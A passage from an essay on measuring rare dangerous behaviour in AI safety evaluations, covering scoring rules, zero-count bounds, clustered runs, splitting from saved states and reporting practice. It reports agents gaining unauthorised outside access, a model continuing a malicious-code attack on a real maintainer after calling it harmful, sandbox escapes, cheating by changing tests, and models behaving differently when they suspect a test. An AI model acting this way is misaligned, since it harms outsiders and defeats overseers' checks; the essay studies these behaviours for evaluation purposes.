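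An evaluation report can change the failure rate it forecasts. If a developer reads that an agent deletes files in 10% of runs and fixes the fault, the later rate might be 1%, and the forecast would score badly because the report prompted the fix. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, since forecasting rain doesn't affect whether it rains. Evaluators can avoid it by making the forecast conditional on the agent being released without changes, then testing the forecast on the unchanged version.

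Release decisions create a subtler bias. If a company releases only models with low forecast rates, no one can check the high forecasts against outcomes in deployment. Some of the released models will have received low forecasts by luck, and those will tend to misbehave more than predicted. The evaluators would then look too optimistic in the published record even if their original forecasts were unbiased. Rerunning the tests on the models the company held back would reveal this bias.

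### Unequal costs

Understating a danger is usually worse than overstating it, but the standard scores penalize overstating a small risk more than understating it by the same factor. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a report of 1 in 100 adds almost five times as much to the expected logarithmic penalty as a report of 1 in 10,000, and 100 times as much to the expected Brier score.

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposes that regulators test how well developers can predict their own models' results. A regulator could penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, but Chan warns that developers would then overestimate to be safe. In Chan's example the developer gives only yes-or-no predictions, which is a weakness when misbehaviour is rare, because a developer who always answered "no" would almost always be right.

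Decision-weighted scores are one reply to Chan's warning. Suppose a company adds safeguards whenever the forecast chance of misbehaviour is above a threshold c. Let unnecessary safeguards cost c and unguarded misbehaviour cost 1 − c, so that safeguards are worthwhile exactly when the true chance is above c. With a threshold of 5% and 8 cases in 100, the two reports lead to these average costs:

- The 3% report leads to no safeguards, and the cost is 0.08 × 0.95 = 0.076.
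- The 10% report leads to safeguards, and the cost is 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.046.

The gap is now about 40%, compared with less than 3% under the Brier score. A single threshold is too crude, because reports of 10% and 90% would get the same score. Evaluators can instead average the loss over many thresholds, giving more weight to those that matter for their decisions. Gneiting and Raftery explain that proper scores for yes-or-no events generally have this form. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, and only 7% of the thresholds lie between 3% and 10%, so it barely separates those two reports. The logarithmic score weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so low thresholds count for much more.

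Weighting each threshold by 1/c² goes further. It leads to a penalty for each run of

y/p + ln p

with an average of q/p + ln p, which is still smallest at p = q. A tenfold understatement now costs almost five times as much as a tenfold overstatement, and an error by a given factor costs the same whether the behaviour is common or rare. On OpenAI's forecasts, calculator hacking would become a far worse miss than fabricated facts. The drawback is that one case of something with a stated probability of 1 in 100,000 adds 100,000 to the total, so this score is usable only with a great many outcomes.

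The choice between proper scores can matter. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast news events with five different proper scores as the reward. The five models differed in calibration and in how they used low probabilities. The researchers also limited all forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% to keep the logarithmic penalty finite. An evaluator who copied that limit would score OpenAI's forecasts of 1.7 and 15.9 cases per 100,000 as if they were both 100 per 100,000, which is 0.1%.

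No scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy for a forecaster who has something besides the score to gain or lose. A company that wants to release a model benefits immediately from stating a low rate, while the bad score arrives months later and may have no consequences for the company. Chan suggests that regulators could respond to poor predictions by requiring more testing or closer monitoring, or by blocking release until the predictions improve.

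## Estimating rare dangerous behaviour from repeated runs

Evaluators rank models by average score, but in a safety evaluation a single run can matter more than the average. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 coding tasks like the login bug and solves 60% of them, but in one run it deletes a customer's only backup. Counting that run as a failure lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points, far less than the usual gap between two passes of the same evaluation on the same model. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the agent would delete about 100 backups in a million customer runs.

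### Existence claims and rate claims

An existence claim is that a model did something at least once under stated conditions, while a rate claim is about how often it does so.

A single transcript can support the claim that a model is capable of dangerous behaviour, provided someone has checked that the transcript is complete, that the named model produced it, and that the grader hasn't misread it. Reruns without the behaviour don't refute the claim, because a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 reruns.

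Estimating the rate of a rare behaviour requires many runs and a denominator that counts only runs in which the behaviour could have occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cyber tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests that might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this scan had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, but only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, so the model probably had no opportunity to gain such access in most of the runs.

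The estimate also depends on whether it counts runs or actions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents in its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 separate actions to the model. Some runs contained several actions, so dividing 17 by 43, which gives 40%, would overstate the share of runs that went wrong.

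### The rule of three

Sometimes a test finds no cases at all. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, for instance, reported no confirmed sabotage by the four models they tested. What a zero count can rule out depends on the number of runs. If each run independently has a probability p of containing the behaviour, the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

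(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

If a behaviour doesn't appear in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The bound is about 3% after 100 runs and 0.3% after 1,000. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but a developer who expects a million runs can't rule out 3,000 cases on the basis of 1,000 runs with none.

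*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to public sets of harmful prompts. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 0.1%, a test of 313 prompts will find no harmful answers 73% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes almost 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight sets reviewed in the paper has 2,100.

The rule also assumes that the evaluator would notice every case. If a monitor catches only 60% of serious acts, the bound after n clean runs becomes 3/(0.6n), or 0.5% for 1,000 runs. Anthropic's first scan missed the fourth incident because it did not include the relevant transcripts, and no bound calculated from the scanned transcripts would have accounted for that omission.

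### Many runs of a few scenarios

Repeated runs can't replace new scenarios in a safety test, just as they can't replace new tasks in a benchmark. An agent might never delete a backup while fixing the login bug, however many times it is run, but still delete one when the disk is full. All four incidents in Anthropic's scans happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows how much the choice of unit can change a bound. In one test, an automated evaluator raised no false alarms among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting the same data as 54 combinations of component and operating condition lowers the limit to 5.4%.

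The usual correction for such clustering divides the number of runs by the design effect. With N scenarios, m runs of each and a within-scenario correlation ρ (the intraclass correlation), the effective sample size is

n_eff = Nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 20 scenarios with 50 runs each and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 1,000 runs therefore count as about 64 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 4.7%.

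| Scenarios | Runs of each | Effective sample size | Upper bound with no cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 64 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 500 | 66 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 270 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Ten times as many runs of the same 20 scenarios hardly help. The effective sample size can never exceed N/ρ, which is 67 here.

A simple case shows where the 4.7% comes from. Suppose the agent misbehaves in about a third of runs in some bad scenarios and never in the others. Fifty runs of a bad scenario would almost certainly expose it, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the 20 scenarios included one. By the exact form of the rule, if all 20 are clean, up to 13.9% of all scenarios could still be bad. The agent would then misbehave in up to a third of 13.9%, or 4.6%, of runs.

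The correction is approximate. If the risk varies more smoothly between scenarios (following a beta distribution, a common choice for rates), the same correlation gives a bound of about 1.9%. The evaluator can't estimate the correlation ρ from a test with no cases, so they have to take it from related behaviour or earlier models, and should report the bound for several values. Even with 1,000 scenarios, the bound applies only to scenarios like the ones the evaluator wrote.

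### Replaying the July incident

In the most serious run of the July incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project while working on a security exercise. The project's maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no harm. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. In October it published a study of how readily the model would do this again.

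Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They summarised the run up to that point using the evaluation's standard method for shortening a long context, then replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona", with neutral ones. They then let models continue the task, with a simulator inventing the tool results so that nothing reached the real internet.

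The researchers mainly varied how clearly the summary showed that the maintainer was a real outsider. They added from 0 to 16 clarifications, in steps of two, and ran each of the nine versions 25 times, for 225 runs per model and 2,250 across ten models. In 42% of these runs, the model carried on with the attack, either by preparing for it or by attempting it.

Mythos 5 carried on in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. The rule of three also applies when every run shows the behaviour, so the true rate in that condition was probably at least 89%. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 31%). The prohibition clearly had a large effect, but 25 runs are too few to tell whether the remaining rate is nearer one in 30 or one in 3.

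The researchers also asked the models about the situation directly, starting from the same summaries. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its behaviour in the task didn't change. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in conditions where they said the attack would do harm, although the gap between their answers and their behaviour depended on how the question was worded. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap.

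All of these runs came from one scenario, so they couldn't show how common the behaviour was in other scenarios. To estimate that, the researchers built 100 simulated security exercises and ran each one two to five times per model. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
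| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The design suits its purpose well because it spreads the runs over many scenarios. If runs of the same scenario had a correlation of 0.3, the 300 runs of Opus 5.5 would count as about 188 independent runs and the 500 of GPT-5.5 as about 227, which gives upper bounds of 1.6% and 1.3% on their rates of dangerous behaviour. The 0.3% rate for Mythos 5.1 comes from a single run, so the data can't establish that its underlying rate differs from those of the two models with none.

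The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 may have different causes. When GPT-5.5 stopped short, its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's were mostly about scope or harm. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse in scenarios where the attack is easier. Opus 5.5 and other recent Anthropic models also suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from this suspicion.

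A model's suspicion that its setting is fake can also distort high rates. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it believed them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the setting as simulated in its reasoning. Mythos 5 made the same statement about real people in July, so their recommendation seems right for claims that a behaviour can occur, but it is less clear that a rate from such runs would hold in deployment.

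In the replay, the models saw an edited summary instead of the original run's full history, and a simulator replaced the network and the people on it. The starting point matters even more for interpreting the results, because the replay began when the model was about to attack. Mythos 5's 25 attacks in 25 runs therefore measure how often it continues from that point, not how often it gets there from the start of a task. Estimating the probability of an attack over a whole task requires multiplying these two probabilities.

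### Branching from saved states

That multiplication is the basis of a method called splitting, which *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) traces back to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. It divides the path to a rare event into stages that are each fairly likely given the one before, and multiplies their probabilities:

P(event) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K

Suppose the dangerous act is deleting customer records, and an agent can do it only after finding an administrator's password and then logging in to the live system. An evaluator could proceed like this:

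1. Start 1,000 fresh runs. The agent finds the password in 100 of them, and the evaluator saves the complete state of each at that moment.
2. Restart each saved state 10 times with new random seeds. Of these 1,000 branches, 50 log in to the live system, and the evaluator saves those states too.
3. Restart each of the 50 states 20 times. Of these 1,000 branches, 20 delete the records.

The estimated probability of a deletion in an ordinary run is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one in 10,000. The estimate took 3,000 runs, two thirds of which started partway through the task. It would take about 200,000 ordinary runs to observe 20 deletions.

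The deletions are now far more common among the branches than they would be in normal use, so each branch needs a weight. A fresh run has a weight of 1, and every split divides the weight equally among the branches. With M fresh runs, the estimate is

P̂ = (1/M) Σ wⱼyⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of final branch j, and yⱼ is 1 if it ends in the act and 0 otherwise. In the example, each final branch has a weight of 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200, so the 20 deletions add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives one in 10,000 again.

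The weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the evaluator restarts some states more often than others. Suppose the chance of deletion is 20% from one saved state and zero from another, and the evaluator runs 90 branches from the first because that state looks suspicious and 10 from the second. The unweighted deletion rate would be 18% on average. With weights of 1/90 and 1/10, the two states count equally, and the estimate averages the correct 10%.

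Splitting requires the evaluator to restore a state fully and continue from it with fresh randomness. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) states this requirement for simulators in general. For an agent, the state includes the context, the files, any running programs and the condition of every outside service. A summary like the one in the AISI replay isn't enough for an unbiased estimate, because the model might act differently with its full history. Restarting with a fixed seed on a deterministic server would also fail, because the branches would be identical.

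The stages also have to cover every route to the act. If the agent can delete the records through a backup tool without logging in, the estimate omits that route and is too low. Stages that have little to do with the real cause are less harmful but save few runs. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) explains that earlier methods were ineffective for events that depend on unlikely timing, because their measure of progress ignored the timers. Some versions choose the stages during the test, from the same runs used to estimate the probabilities. *SCARCE* (2026) warns that the running estimate then depends on the path the test has taken, and adds a statistical bound to control for this.

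Branches from a shared state aren't independent, either. If only two of the 1,000 fresh runs had found the password, 10,000 branches from those two would still provide little information about other ways of finding it. As with repeated runs of one scenario, the evaluator should report how many separate original runs the observed cases came from.

Importance sampling, a related method, changes the model instead of the starting point. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweights them to match the original. An answer that is 100 times as likely from the unsafe version gets a weight of 1/100. The method fails if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of unsafe answer that the original does give. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that the few such answers sampled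 then get enormous weights, and the estimate can collapse. Importance sampling also requires the token probabilities of both versions, which outside testers of a closed model usually can't get.

### Extrapolating to deployment

Even these methods need to reach the behaviour at least a few times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that hadn't appeared in testing. They used each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the prompt produces the behaviour. A prompt that has never produced a harmful answer may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and a much larger set of prompts from the same source may include some with much higher probabilities.

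Their method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test and converts each probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

It then fits a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the fraction of prompts that score at least ψ. Extending the line gives an estimate of the score of the most dangerous of n prompts, where n is much larger than the number of prompts tested.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% each have a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ of causing harm, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves between the worst prompt in 100 and the worst in 1,000. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 10⁻², or 1%, and the worst of 100,000 will have about 10%. A developer would have good reason to worry, even though every prompt in the test had only a small chance of causing harm.

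Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their test sizes, they came that close 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

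These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users find new applications or attackers adapt to the model. The method also assumes that the test reaches the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. If a rare type of prompt is dangerous for a different reason and doesn't appear in the test, the forecast will miss it. Because the fit uses only ten values, a slightly different set of prompts can change the forecast considerably. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while a popular model may answer billions of requests.

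The evidence for agents is weaker. Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but they used multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 when no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. Answers to such questions may not predict what an agent will do, since Mythos 5 often gave the right answer about an attack in the AISI replay and carried on with it anyway.

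Applying the method to actions would require estimating a probability for each scenario from complete runs. With 100 runs per scenario, a behaviour with a true rate of one in 1,000 would be estimated at zero about 90% of the time, and an estimate of zero has no finite score, so it can't be used to fit the line. Even at 100 runs each, testing 1,000 scenarios would take 100,000 runs. Evaluators could reduce this number by stopping early on scenarios that look safe and branching from saved states in the rest, but any error in the ten highest estimates would directly affect the forecast.

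## How safety evaluation results are reported and what could change

Readers of a safety report can calculate bounds on the rate of rare behaviour only if the report gives the number of runs and scenarios. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's reports gave counts for some headline results and only percentages or verbal summaries for others. Official guidance recommends more detail, but it is mostly voluntary and focuses on capability tests.

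### What companies and outside testers publish

AI companies usually release a major model with a system card, a long report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, describes the model's election-integrity results in its executive summary as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 but "within the margin of error". That sentence doesn't give the width of the margin, which matters because a ten-point margin, unlike a one-point margin, would not rule out a serious decline.

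Three weeks earlier, Anthropic reported in the card for Mythos 5.1 that some unwanted actions the model took to complete users' tasks occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single model output, and an agent run contains many. If a run has 50 completions and each unwanted action falls in a different run, a rate of 0.01% per completion becomes 0.5% per run, or one run in 200. The reported rate also excludes any unwanted actions that the monitoring missed.

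A count is often more useful than a percentage because readers can calculate the uncertainty from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the Mythos 5.2 card's report of a biology exercise in which 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. That count gives a 95% interval of 57% to 93%, or wider if members of the same team influenced each other's answers. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model hadn't reached the next biology threshold, but complains that nobody knows what result would have met it.

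Outside testers depend heavily on what the company provides. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from information supplied by Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. Even if two models were equally good, about 11 of 212 benchmarks would show a difference at the 5% significance level by chance.

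In November, METR published its findings on an early version of Mythos 5.2, dated 23 September. METR disclosed that Anthropic had been able to edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. "Unlikely" could mean 5% or 40%, so nobody can later score how accurate that judgment was.

In the UK AI Security Institute's study of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues do better on this point by giving the number of runs for each model, so readers can calculate their own intervals.

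Anthropic states in its summary for Opus 5.5 that the agent tests ran without the extra safeguards used in production. But it doesn't report memory limits, time limits or the number of crashed runs with any of its headline figures above. Anthropic's own Terminal-Bench experiment showed that such details can move a score by several points.

### What the guidance asks for

The US standards agency NIST released the first public draft of its guidance on benchmark testing, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the guidance is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, and international guidance published in July still referred to the initial draft.

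According to comments from Princeton University, the draft treats the number of runs per test item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and it separates the randomness of a model's answers from the effect of which items are in the test. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for single items as well as totals, and it lists releasing transcripts and measuring worst-case behaviour as emerging practices.

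The July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is more specific. It recommends that evaluators run several trials per item, report standard errors or intervals, and keep full logs with the model version, provider, code version and settings. It warns that outputs vary even at temperature 0 because of batching. It also treats preregistration, or agreeing on methods before collecting data, as best practice. An evaluator following this advice would publish most of what a reader needs to judge run-to-run noise.

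However, the guidance sets aside agentic and propensity tests and doesn't cover how to interpret results. Evaluators of agents are still working out their methods. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members of the network discussed the difficulties of testing agents when they met in Seoul that month.

NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. It covers uplift, the extra help that people get from AI on a task. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be demonstrably reproducible as well as valid.

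### Is 3.1% better than 3.3%?

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos and Fable as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. One test put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment they were supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

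The number of scenarios determines which of these differences mean anything. If each model attempts n independent scenarios, the standard error of the gap between two rates is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the two gaps, in percentage points, for several possible values of n.

| Scenarios per model | Opus 5.5 minus Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5 minus Mythos 5.2 |
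|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.7 to 5.1 | 26 to 46 |
| 360 | −2.4 to 2.8 | 31 to 41 |
| 1,000 | −1.3 to 1.7 | 33 to 39 |
| 10,000 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 35 to 37 |

Even 10,000 scenarios would not be enough to distinguish Mythos 5.2 from Opus 5.5. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 points would require about 121,000 scenarios per model.

If both models attempted the same scenarios once each, the smallest number of scenarios consistent with the rounded rates of 3.1% and 3.3% is 359, with 11 cases for Mythos 5.2 and 12 for Opus 5.5. The models would then differ by a single scenario, so on this evidence they are tied. The estimate of 359 fails if the models attempted different numbers of scenarios, or if each percentage is an average over repeated runs.

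The newer models do, however, almost certainly behave better than Mythos 5 in this test. Even if many of the scenarios were so similar that they were worth only 20 independent ones, a difference of eight cases in 20 against one in 20 would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.02).

It is less clear whether the models would behave better in real use, because they may have recognised the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a separate set of audits in which Anthropic examined the models' internal states. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. cheema mainly criticises the card for giving little information about which way this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

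The size of the effect matters because it could reverse the order of the two models. Suppose the same percentages applied to the sandbox test, and awareness prevented every escape in the scenarios where the models were aware. Without awareness, Mythos 5.2's rate would have been 3.1 / 0.57, or 5.4%, and Opus 5.5's would have been 3.3 / 0.64, or 5.2%. Nobody knows whether these assumptions are right, but even a moderate effect could easily exceed the 0.2-point gap.

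### Error bars and reliability measures

Proposals for better reporting started with ordinary statistics. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended publishing a standard error with every score, adjusting that error for groups of related questions, and comparing two models question by question.

Comparing two agents scenario by scenario can make safety tests much more precise. Suppose agent A misbehaves in 40 of 400 scenarios and agent B in 20 of the same 400. If the evaluator ignores the pairing, the gap of 5 percentage points has a standard error of 1.9 points. But if B's 20 cases are all among A's 40, the agents behave differently in only 20 scenarios, and the paired standard error is 1.1 points. Evaluators can get this extra precision without more runs, as long as they keep the results for each scenario.

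NIST took the statistics further in February 2026 with a report called AI 800-3, which recommends generalised linear mixed models. In the simplest version, the chance pᵢⱼ that model j succeeds on item i satisfies

ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aⱼ − dᵢ

where aⱼ is the model's ability and dᵢ is the item's difficulty, which varies from item to item according to a normal distribution. NIST tested the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It estimated accuracy beyond the particular questions in the test, and measured the uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression. An evaluator could add a term for the scaffold or the wording of the prompt. The method is less helpful for very rare behaviour, because a handful of cases can't show how the risk varies between scenarios.

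Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton want reports to cover reliability as well as accuracy. They define twelve measures in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose.

Their measure of outcome consistency is

C = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

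where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed on a task. C is 1 if every task always succeeds or always fails, and it should be 0 if every task is a coin toss. This is closely related to the noise in a benchmark score. Since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), the standard deviation of one pass over N tasks is √((1 − C) / 4N). A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to a C of 0.55.

C overstates how consistent agents are when each task is run only a few times. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task gets an average C of 0.2 instead of 0, because its observed success rates differ from 50% by chance. In the 500-task example, five runs per task would raise C from 0.55 to about 0.64. Evaluators should therefore compare agents only when they have used the same number of runs, or correct for the difference.

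The Princeton safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of violations. An agent that commits minor violations (weight 0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits disastrous violations (weight 1) in 1% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average because averaging would hide rare disasters. The safety score can hide them too, so a report should give frequency and severity separately.

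In their comments to NIST, the Princeton researchers, who run each task five times, asked for repeated runs to become a basic requirement instead of an optional setting. They also want reports to include results from tests with reworded prompts and injected faults, along with the worst outcomes and the spread of severity. These requests are sensible for an agent that will act without supervision, but they may not be worth the effort for a quick comparison of two chat models.

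### What the weather tools would add

**Ensemble spread.** Ordinary statistics can already describe the spread of identical reruns with a standard error, and a mixed model can separate several sources of variation. Evaluators could also borrow from weather forecasting the practice of deliberately varying the set-up, then checking later whether the spread was wide enough. The total number of runs can stay the same, so most of the extra work is in building and checking the set-ups. That work is worth doing for any result that affects a release.

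A predictability horizon is how long two runs with a shared seed stay alike. It is useful to engineers but doesn't belong in a standard safety report. Few readers need it, because a claim about how often an agent cheats doesn't depend on it. Measuring it also takes extra pairs of runs, and outsiders testing a closed model usually can't control the conditions well enough.

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty of a rate under the test conditions, but it can't show whether the rate will hold elsewhere. A forecast with a date and a scoring rule would let readers check that, and after enough forecasts they could see which kinds of evaluation tend to mislead. Writing the forecast takes almost no effort, though someone has to pay for the new runs that test it. The Princeton measures already include the Brier score for an agent's confidence in its own work, and evaluators would be using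 it to score their own forecasts.

Scoring is a bigger change than adding error bars or variance components, which are already standard statistics. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 show that a company can do it for chat, but nobody has shown that it works for long agent runs.

### The case against more detailed reports

Long agent runs are expensive, and outside testers have little time. Suppose each run takes eight hours and a tester can keep 20 going day and night. The tester could complete 600 runs in ten days, and even if all of them were clean, the upper bound on the rate would still be 0.5%. There wouldn't be time to repeat everything with four scaffolds, but the tester could divide the 600 runs among several set-ups. Reporting the number of runs, crashes and scenarios adds no testing time.

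Release decisions are also yes or no, so a company needs a rule for turning evidence such as a probability into a decision. For example, it could promise to add monitoring if the upper end of the interval exceeds 6%. Publishing the rule before the test would answer Mowshowitz's complaint and make it harder to move the threshold after seeing the result.

A forecast of 14% looks scientific even if half of it is guesswork, and readers may trust it more than a plain "unlikely". Evaluators can reduce this false precision by forecasting broad ranges and saying which parts come from data and which from judgement. Vague words are also a problem, because a forecaster who uses them can never be clearly wrong.

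The hardest objection to answer is that test design errors are often larger than run-to-run noise, and extra runs don't reduce them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) makes eight recommendations for better benchmarks, and only one is about statistical comparison. The others include defining what the test should measure, choosing representative tasks and analysing errors.

This objection is right about priorities. An evaluator with money for 500 more runs should usually write new scenarios and read transcripts before repeating old ones. The Princeton researchers found, for example, that grading errors in a customer-service benchmark made agents look overconfident when they had solved the task. But the objection also strengthens the case for scored forecasts. Narrow error bars look just as convincing around a badly designed test as around a good one, whereas a forecast for new conditions can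 visibly fail.

### A model report

Every number in the following example report is invented. An evaluator has tested how often Agent Z cheats on bug-fixing tasks like the login bug, either by changing the tests or by writing code that recognises the test inputs.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Agent Z cheats in about 4% of runs on bug-fixing tasks of this kind. |
| What it predicts | The number of cases when a second laboratory makes 400 runs on 100 new scenarios from the same source, with its own scaffold and the same model version. It doesn't predict the rate among customers. |
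| Runs per scenario | 200 scenarios with 4 runs each, or 800 runs. |
| Perturbations | Two scaffolds, each with the original instructions and one rewording. Every scenario ran once in each of the four combinations. |
| Settings | Temperature 1, three times the recommended memory, and an eight-hour limit. |
| Failed runs | 24 further runs crashed, and the evaluator replaced them. |
| Rate | 32 cases in 800 runs, or 4.0%, with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 6.3%. |
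| Rate by combination | 2.5%, 3.5%, 4.0% and 6.0%. |
| Worst scenario | 31 cases in 40 extra runs, or 78%, with an interval of 62% to 88%. |
| Grading | A model flagged 41 runs. People confirmed 32 of them, and found no cheating in 200 of the other 759. |
| Replayable seeds | One published seed per run, on a batch-invariant server with saved tool results. All 32 cases replayed exactly. |
| Decision rule, set in advance | Extra monitoring if the upper end of the interval is above 6%. |
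| Date for scoring | 1 June 2027, with the logarithmic score. |

The interval accounts for correlation between runs of the same scenario. The 32 cases came from only 21 scenarios, which implies a correlation of about 0.3, so the 800 runs count as roughly 421 independent ones. If the evaluator had treated all 800 as independent, the interval's upper end would have been 5.6% instead of 6.3%, and the company would have decided against extra monitoring.

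The rates for the four combinations of scaffold and wording range from 2.5% to 6.0%, but differences that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. The report should therefore give all four rates without claiming that one scaffold makes the agent more honest.

The evaluator ran each of 200 scenarios four times. Picking the worst scenario from so few runs partly selects for bad luck, so the evaluator ran it 40 more times with new seeds and reported only the new runs for it. These runs don't count towards the overall rate, because the evaluator chose the scenario for its bad results.

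The other entries show how much uncertainty the interval leaves out. If all 24 crashed runs had contained cheating, the rate would have been 6.8%. People read 200 of the runs the grader passed and found no cheating, but this only rules out, at the 95% level, a miss rate above about 1.5%. The grader could therefore have missed as many as 11 cases among the 759 runs it passed, which would put the rate at 5.4%. Checking more of the unflagged runs would probably be a better use of money than running the agent again.

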